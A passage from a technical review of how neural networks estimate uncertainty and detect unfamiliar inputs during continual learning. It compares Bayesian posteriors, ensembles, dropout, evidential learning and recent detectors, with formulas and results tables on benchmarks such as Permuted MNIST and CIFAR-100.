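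Henning (2022), in *Knowledge uncertainty and lifelong learning in neural systems*, extends this warning to fully Bayesian networks. In a chapter written with D'Angelo, he examines infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference because they are equivalent to Gaussian processes, and finds that the kernels of common architectures need not produce high uncertainty away from the data. He also gives the example of a model that contains only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once data from one region rule out the first function, the model has no uncertainty about the second, even in regions without data. Exact inference is therefore not enough for detection, which also needs a prior that allows many different functions away from the data.

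### Noticing that the task has changed

Titsias and colleagues use the return to the prior to detect new tasks. For each image in a batch, they compare the Gaussian posterior of the output with its prior by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions. If both have mean zero and r is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance, the result is

$$\ell=\frac{(1-r)^2}{4r}.$$

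In the radial-kernel example, ℓ is 24.5 at the stored input, 0.05 at x = 1 and 0.00008 at x = 2. A low value means that the data provide little information about that input. Before training on each batch, the method runs a t-test to check whether the batch's scores are significantly lower than the previous batch's. It takes a large enough drop as a sign of a new task.

With the t-test threshold at 5, the method found every change on Split MNIST without false alarms. On Permuted MNIST, it found 94% of the changes, and 95% of its alarms were correct. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, it found 75% of the changes, and 71% of its alarms were correct. Titsias and colleagues suspect that the Omniglot results were worse because the batches were smaller, with 32 images instead of at least 100.

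Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, reported that mutual information spikes at the start of each new task on Fashion-MNIST. Their model uses variational generative replay, in which a Bayesian classifier trains on new data along with imitations of old images produced by generative models. They propose that the model detect task changes itself by comparing its uncertainty on incoming data with the recent average.

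Farquhar and Gal also explain why success on Permuted MNIST proves little. A newly shuffled digit looks unlike anything the network has seen, so the network is uncertain about it. In practice, new situations tend to resemble old ones, and a network makes confident mistakes. Farquhar and Gal's Fashion-MNIST result is more persuasive because new kinds of clothing can look like old ones.

Henning and colleagues compared uncertainty, measured as entropy, with the training loss as a signal for detecting task boundaries on ten permuted tasks. Both could mark every boundary without error, but the thresholds that did so covered 66% of the signal's range for entropy and only 14% for the loss. Entropy would therefore leave more room for error in choosing a threshold in advance, and it also needs no labels.

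These tests on permuted digits are close to the stricter test missing from the Fashion-MNIST comparisons, but they use batches, which are much easier to judge than single images. If the posterior were shrinking, the spikes would be lower late in the stream, but none of the three papers tracks them over hundreds of tasks.

### Growing memory and generators that forget

Prediction in Posterior Meta-Replay takes more computation as the number of tasks grows. With 100 tasks and 100 draws for each, classifying one image takes 10,000 forward passes, compared with 100 for a single posterior. Training need not slow down in the same way, because penalising changes to one randomly chosen old task per step worked about as well as penalising all of them. The method also needs task boundaries during training, or a detector that finds them. If more data for an old task arrive later, its posterior has to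 be updated. Henning and colleagues suggest using an online method such as FOO-VB within each task, but precision would then accumulate within the task as before.

The main drawback of the Gaussian-process method is the amount of data it stores. Its accuracy over ten permuted tasks averaged 94.3% with 200 stored images per task, but only 61.7% with ten per task. At 200 images per task, a stream of 200 tasks would require 40,000 images, or about 31 million pixel values, while MESU's means and variances for the 50-unit digit network take about 79,000 numbers. Titsias and colleagues leave a fixed-size memory to future work.

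Generative replay avoids storing images, but the generator must itself learn continually. In the usual version, it trains on its own imitations of old tasks, so errors accumulate with every round. Henning and colleagues cite an experiment by von Oswald and colleagues in which this drift reduced accuracy to chance level over 100 permuted tasks. Storing a separate generator for each task in a hypernetwork gave 96.0%, compared with 85.8% for Posterior Meta-Replay on the same kind of stream. However, these tasks use digits, which are easy to imitate, and Henning and colleagues report that replay gets worse rapidly as images become more complex. In a Bayesian classifier, every generated image also counts as an observation and narrows the posterior, so a faulty generator makes the classifier more certain on the basis of images that no longer resemble the old task.

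### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has developed the two ideas mainly to improve accuracy. Zhuo, Hao and Kuruoğlu (2025), in *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation*, replace the single Gaussian over the weights with a mixture of several and compare output distributions at chosen inputs. They find that the mixture gives the highest final average accuracy when it keeps the original prior and uses stored data to represent old tasks. In the single-Gaussian method they build on, the uncertainty over functions comes from independent weight variances, so it collapses if those variances do. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) also holds outputs in place at selected inputs, but chooses them by their position inside a learned region rather than by uncertainty.

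Among the newer hypernetworks, the one in *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) generates a single set of weights per task, so there is no posterior to sample from. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) still picks the task with the lowest entropy, but it computes that entropy from one set of class probabilities, so it cannot separate ignorance from noise. It also adds parameters for every new class.

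*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) can infer the task without predictive uncertainty. One version uses the mean and variance of each colour channel in a batch. It would fail on Permuted MNIST, since shuffling the pixels of a greyscale image changes neither value. Another version uses the gradient of the loss, but it needs true labels, because the gradients were nearly the same for every task when the network's own predictions were used as labels.

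No one appears to have tested a per-task or function-space posterior over several hundred tasks. Henning and colleagues used the longest stream for these methods, 100 permuted tasks, which is half the length of MESU's and a tenth of BiMU's.

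## Ensembles and single networks trained in sequence

Many networks estimate uncertainty without storing a variance for any weight. They also get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they train on a sequence of tasks, but the evidence suggests that this is mainly due to forgetting and a bias toward recent classes.

### Where an ensemble's disagreement comes from

A deep ensemble is a handful of separately trained networks with the same architecture. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, attributes the differences between members to their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. Disagreement between members plays the same role as disagreement between posterior draws, and the same formula for mutual information applies.

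The 1/(Ht) law does not apply to ensembles, because they never add up precisions. Suppose each member is trained on the earlier parabolic loss, ½H(w − a)², by gradient descent with a constant learning rate η. If two members see the same batches in the same order, every update multiplies the gap between their values of w by 1 − ηH. With H = 0.01 and η = 0.1, 37% of the gap remains after 1,000 updates and about 0.005% after 10,000, so the gap closes much faster than a Bayesian spread would shrink. If the members see the batches in different orders, noise keeps their values of w apart. The variance between them settles at about ½ηHs², where s² is the variance of the batches' lowest points a, and further training does not reduce it. With the same H and η, and s² = 100, this variance is 0.05.

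Ensemble members keep their starting differences in directions where the loss has no curvature. In the example of two inputs that were always equal in training, both weights receive the same gradient, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. With a starting variance of 1 per weight, the output variance for the unfamiliar input (1, −1) stays at 2. The exact posterior also gives 2, while the mean-field posterior without forgetting gave 0.02. An ensemble therefore avoids the mean-field error without storing any correlations.

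A long sequence of tasks could still erase these differences. Each new task adds curvature in directions that were flat before, and the members converge along them. Weight decay shrinks the differences even without data, because it pulls every member's idle weights toward zero. Members that start as copies of one pretrained network don't differ in the copied weights to begin with. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

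Monte Carlo dropout produces disagreement within a single network by switching off random units at prediction time. If it removes each input with probability one half and doubles the rest, the output variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(z)=\sum_i w_i^2\,x_i^2.$$

The size of the weight replaces σᵢ, so more data alone do not shrink the variance. But a weight that training never used may be close to zero, especially with weight decay. An unfamiliar input that relies on such weights then causes little disagreement, whereas it would cause a lot in a Bayesian network.

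### Ensembles on short task sequences

No study appears to have tracked disagreement in an ensemble or dropout network over a long stream of tasks. The closest experiments use short streams and mostly measure accuracy. In *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model*, Doan, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar (2022) trained up to ten networks on sequences of five tasks, either rotated digits or groups of CIFAR-100 classes. Independently trained members became good at different tasks, and their average prediction was almost always more accurate than the best member's. *CoSCL* (2022) reports similar specialisation among small networks trained in parallel.

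Members that specialise in this way may also forget an old task to different degrees. Their predictions on that task's images would then diverge, raising the ensemble's uncertainty about those images. This would be the opposite of vanishing uncertainty, but it would also harm detection, because familiar images would start to look unfamiliar.

Sharing weights reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs, but it also makes the members more alike. In *BatchEnsemble* (2020), all members share one weight matrix, and each member rescales it with its own small set of factors. These members disagreed less than independent networks did. When Doan and colleagues tied members together, the ensemble forgot less but learned new tasks less well.

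For dropout, *PRISM-AMC* (2026) tests a continual learner that classifies radio signals by modulation type. With each of eleven types left out of training in turn, the average ROC AUC for detecting the missing type was 0.696. This score is modest, but a single average cannot show whether detection was better earlier.

### Disagreement that falls with size

Ensembles can also lose disagreement as they grow, even when the data stay the same. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) sorts trained networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures the disagreement between groups. With M networks per group, the variance of a group's average is 1/M of a single network's variance. For small variances, the mutual information between groups falls in the same proportion, and it tends to zero as M grows. This decline resembles the 1/t law, with group size in place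 of data, but the individual networks disagree as much as before.

Kirsch split 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12 and tested them on unfamiliar images of house numbers. Both mutual information and the ROC AUC fell as the groups grew. However, the number of groups also fell, from 24 to 2. An estimate from two groups is far noisier than one from 24, and this alone could have lowered the ROC AUC.

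Kirsch suspects that wide networks average internally in a similar way. In ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, yet the ROC AUC against Fashion-MNIST rose slightly. The scores were lower overall, but their ranking was no worse. Kirsch also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training is supposed to bring every ensemble member to the same function. That holds only if the networks' outputs before training are negligible. With ordinary starting weights, some differences between members remain away from the training data, even at infinite width.

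In another test, Kirsch trained masks that switch off different parts of one wide network. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as a real ensemble, so the wide network still contained varied solutions. However, they worked less well as a detector than the wide network's plain entropy.

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the amount of training data as well as the width. On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten convolutional networks became more uncertain as the training set grew to about a thousand images, and less uncertain after that. A law like 1/t cannot describe this rise and fall. One possible reason for the rise is that, with a fixed number of passes, small datasets gave the networks too few updates to move far from their nearly uniform starting predictions.

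With fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the ROC AUC for house numbers fell below 0.5 when the network was wide and had little data, or was narrow and had a lot of data. The latter case resembles MESU's or BiMU's test networks late in a stream. But Fellaji and Pennerath trained on all the data together, so their result does not show a decline over successive tasks.

### Forgetting and recency bias

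Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, tested detectors after each stage of a task sequence. They separated images into three groups: those from learned classes that the network still classified correctly, those it had once classified correctly but now got wrong, and those from classes it had not yet learned. One sequence had ten stages, each with 20 new classes of small photographs. The simplest detector, which uses the highest class probability, did best overall.

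After plain training, the detector's ROC AUC was 0.80 for images from the latest stage and 0.64 for images from earlier stages. Two methods that limit forgetting raised the AUC for earlier stages to 0.75 and 0.77, but lowered it for the latest stage to 0.74 and 0.77. All the familiar images in these scores were correctly classified, so misclassification does not explain the gap between stages. With plain training, the detector's error in separating forgotten images from new classes was about 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

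Forgetting can also lower an overall ROC AUC as tasks accumulate, because this value is the average over the groups of familiar images, weighted by their size. If the latest task always has a ROC AUC of 0.9 and every older task 0.6, the overall value for tasks of equal size falls from 0.75 after two tasks to 0.63 after ten, only because old images make up a larger share of the total.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (He and Zhu, 2022) gives an early explanation of why this happens. He and Zhu consider a system that receives unlabelled images and must decide whether each belongs to a known class before learning from it. Detection depends on the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, which they say narrows for two reasons. First, without old training data, the network's outputs become biased toward new classes. Second, methods that prevent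 forgetting restrict how the weights can change, which lowers confidence in general.

The bias can reverse a ranking of images by confidence, even in a network with only one old and one new class. Suppose an image of the old class gives outputs of 4 for the old class and 1 for the new, for a confidence of 0.95, and an unfamiliar image gives 1 for both, for a confidence of 0.5. If training on the new class raises its output by 2 for every image, the old image's confidence falls to 0.73 and the unfamiliar image's rises to 0.88. The weights in this example have no variances, so a collapse in variance cannot have caused the reversal.

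He and Zhu correct the bias by dividing each class's output by the length of its weight vector. They then divide the highest class probability by the entropy within that class's task, which favours images that clearly fit one class in the task. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with the next task's classes as the unfamiliar images, the two corrections together raised the average ROC AUC from 0.679 to 0.754. Either one alone gave about 0.71. Neither correction changes the trained weights, so some of the lost ability to detect unfamiliar images could be recovered by adjusting the outputs.

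### Evidence in place of variance

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply it to a sequence of tasks. The evidence eₖ for class k sets the parameter αₖ = eₖ + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. With C classes and S the sum of all αₖ, two measures of uncertainty follow:

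$$\text{vacuity}=\frac{C}{S},\qquad \text{dissonance}=\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\sum_{j\ne k}b_j\left(1-\frac{|b_j-b_k|}{b_j+b_k}\right)}{\sum_{j\ne k}b_j},\qquad b_k=\frac{e_k}{S}.$$

Vacuity measures a lack of evidence, and dissonance measures conflict among the evidence. With ten classes and no evidence, vacuity is 1. With 90 units of evidence for a single class, vacuity is 0.1 and dissonance is zero. If the 90 units are split evenly between two classes, vacuity is still 0.1 but dissonance is 0.9.

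The network also trained on 20 stored images per class and was penalized for changing its old outputs. Its classification accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network trained with the same stored images and penalty. The table compares detection on CIFAR-100, averaged over the sequence. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so random guessing would miss 95%.

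| Score | ROC AUC, 5 tasks | Missed, 5 tasks | ROC AUC, 10 tasks | Missed, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.724 | 76% | 0.644 | 86% |
| Dissonance | 0.570 | 96% | 0.557 | 96% |
| He and Zhu's score | 0.672 | 90% | 0.625 | 91% |
| Highest class probability | 0.663 | 90% | 0.611 | 92% |

Vacuity is the best of these scores, but it still misses most unfamiliar images. Aguilar and colleagues also measured the latest and the older classes separately in the five-task sequence:

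| After task | Missed, latest classes as familiar | Missed, older classes as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | no older classes yet |
| 2 | 52% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 91% |
| 4 | 73% | 90% |

Average vacuity was low for the latest classes, high for unseen classes, and in between for older classes. As training went on, vacuity for the older classes rose toward the level for unseen classes. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. In a variance collapse, uncertainty on unseen classes would instead fall toward the level for familiar classes.

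Some of the rise could come from the formula itself. If C counts the classes learned so far, an image with 90 units of evidence has a vacuity of 0.18 with 20 classes and 0.53 with 100. A fixed threshold would therefore flag a growing number of familiar images. But this effect cannot change the ranking of images at any one stage, so it does not explain the poor detection in the table.

Forgetting does not explain the decline for the latest classes either, since the network has only just learned them. The protections against forgetting may have made later classes harder to learn. The unseen classes also change from one stage to the next, and some may be easier to detect than others.

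### A classifier made of local units

The most recent detector designed for this problem, from Udayangani, Salim and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026), addresses the bias directly. It stores no old images, which rules out the usual ways of comparing a new image with past training data. That leaves mainly confidence scores, which degrade for the reasons He and Zhu gave. In the paper's tests, detection was much worse when the familiar images came from the oldest classes than when they came from the newest.

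Their system keeps a large pretrained image network fixed and trains small add-ons for each task, called prompts, with a classifier on top. The classifier is a form of Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). It passes each feature z through a row of bell curves,

$$\phi_i(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{(z-c_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with evenly spaced centres cᵢ, and computes the class outputs as weighted sums of the results. Here σ is the width of a curve and has nothing to do with a posterior. A training image changes mainly the weights of curves near its own feature values, so new tasks disturb distant regions less.

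The version for detection, TA-KAN, uses narrower curves for older tasks. In a five-task sequence, the width rises in equal steps from half the spacing between centres for the first task to the full spacing for the last. At a distance of one spacing from its centre, the narrowest curve has a height of 0.14 and the widest 0.61. The narrow curves separate old classes more sharply from similar unfamiliar images. At test time, the system compares the image's features with each task's learned vectors, called keys, and uses the width for the task with the closest key. It also multiplies the highest class probability by a rescaled similarity to that key, so an image must fit both a class and a task to count as familiar.

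The table gives the ROC AUC at the end of sequences of 5 and 20 tasks on CUB-200 (bird species), ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of objects), and CIFAR-100.

| Classifier and score | CUB-200 (5, 20) | ImageNet-R (5, 20) | CIFAR-100 (5, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, highest probability | 0.793, 0.796 | 0.854, 0.853 | 0.907, 0.863 |
| KAN, highest probability | 0.835, 0.819 | 0.848, 0.854 | 0.897, 0.868 |
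| KAN, He and Zhu's score | 0.846, 0.802 | 0.855, 0.858 | 0.922, 0.873 |
| TA-KAN with key similarity | 0.864, 0.848 | 0.859, 0.861 | 0.913, 0.879 |

TA-KAN's gains are clear on the bird images, where classes differ in small details, and slight elsewhere. He and Zhu's score does better on CIFAR-100 with five tasks. The choice of score can also matter more than the architecture. On ImageNet-R, using the plain linear classifier's entropy as the score gave 0.872 with 5 tasks and 0.865 with 20, both higher than TA-KAN's results in the table. With 20 tasks, however, it missed 53% of unfamiliar images, while TA-KAN missed 43%.

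The 20-task sequences split the same classes into smaller groups, so they contain no more data. They provide little evidence about how a thousand tasks would affect these detectors.

### Telling the causes apart

These causes should affect uncertainty scores differently:

| Cause | Recent familiar images | Old familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | little change | uncertainty rises | little change |
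| Bias toward recent classes | uncertainty falls | uncertainty rises | uncertainty falls |
| Variance collapse | uncertainty falls | uncertainty falls | uncertainty falls to the familiar level |

Some detectors also become less reliable because they use outdated statistics. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) compared more than 450 combinations of learning and detection methods on CIFAR-100 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*. Simple scores based on the network's outputs were the most reliable. Detectors that compare an image's features with stored class averages mostly did worse, because later training changes the features but not the stored averages.

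The same learning method can also fail in opposite ways, by forgetting earlier tasks or by becoming too rigid to learn new ones. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, EWC and SI averaged only 9% accuracy after ten tasks, about what a network scores if it retains just the last ten of the 100 classes, and they were among the worst methods for detection. On the long digit streams, EWC and SI detected clothing poorly in the narrow network, partly because they had become too rigid to learn the latest task well.

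In their permuted-digit tests, Bonnet and colleagues and Cottart and colleagues use only the latest permutation as familiar data, so forgetting old tasks cannot directly lower the ROC AUC. A bias toward recent classes is also unlikely, because every task contains all ten digits. If the network has learned the latest task, these tests are therefore better at detecting a variance collapse than tests that pool old and new classes.
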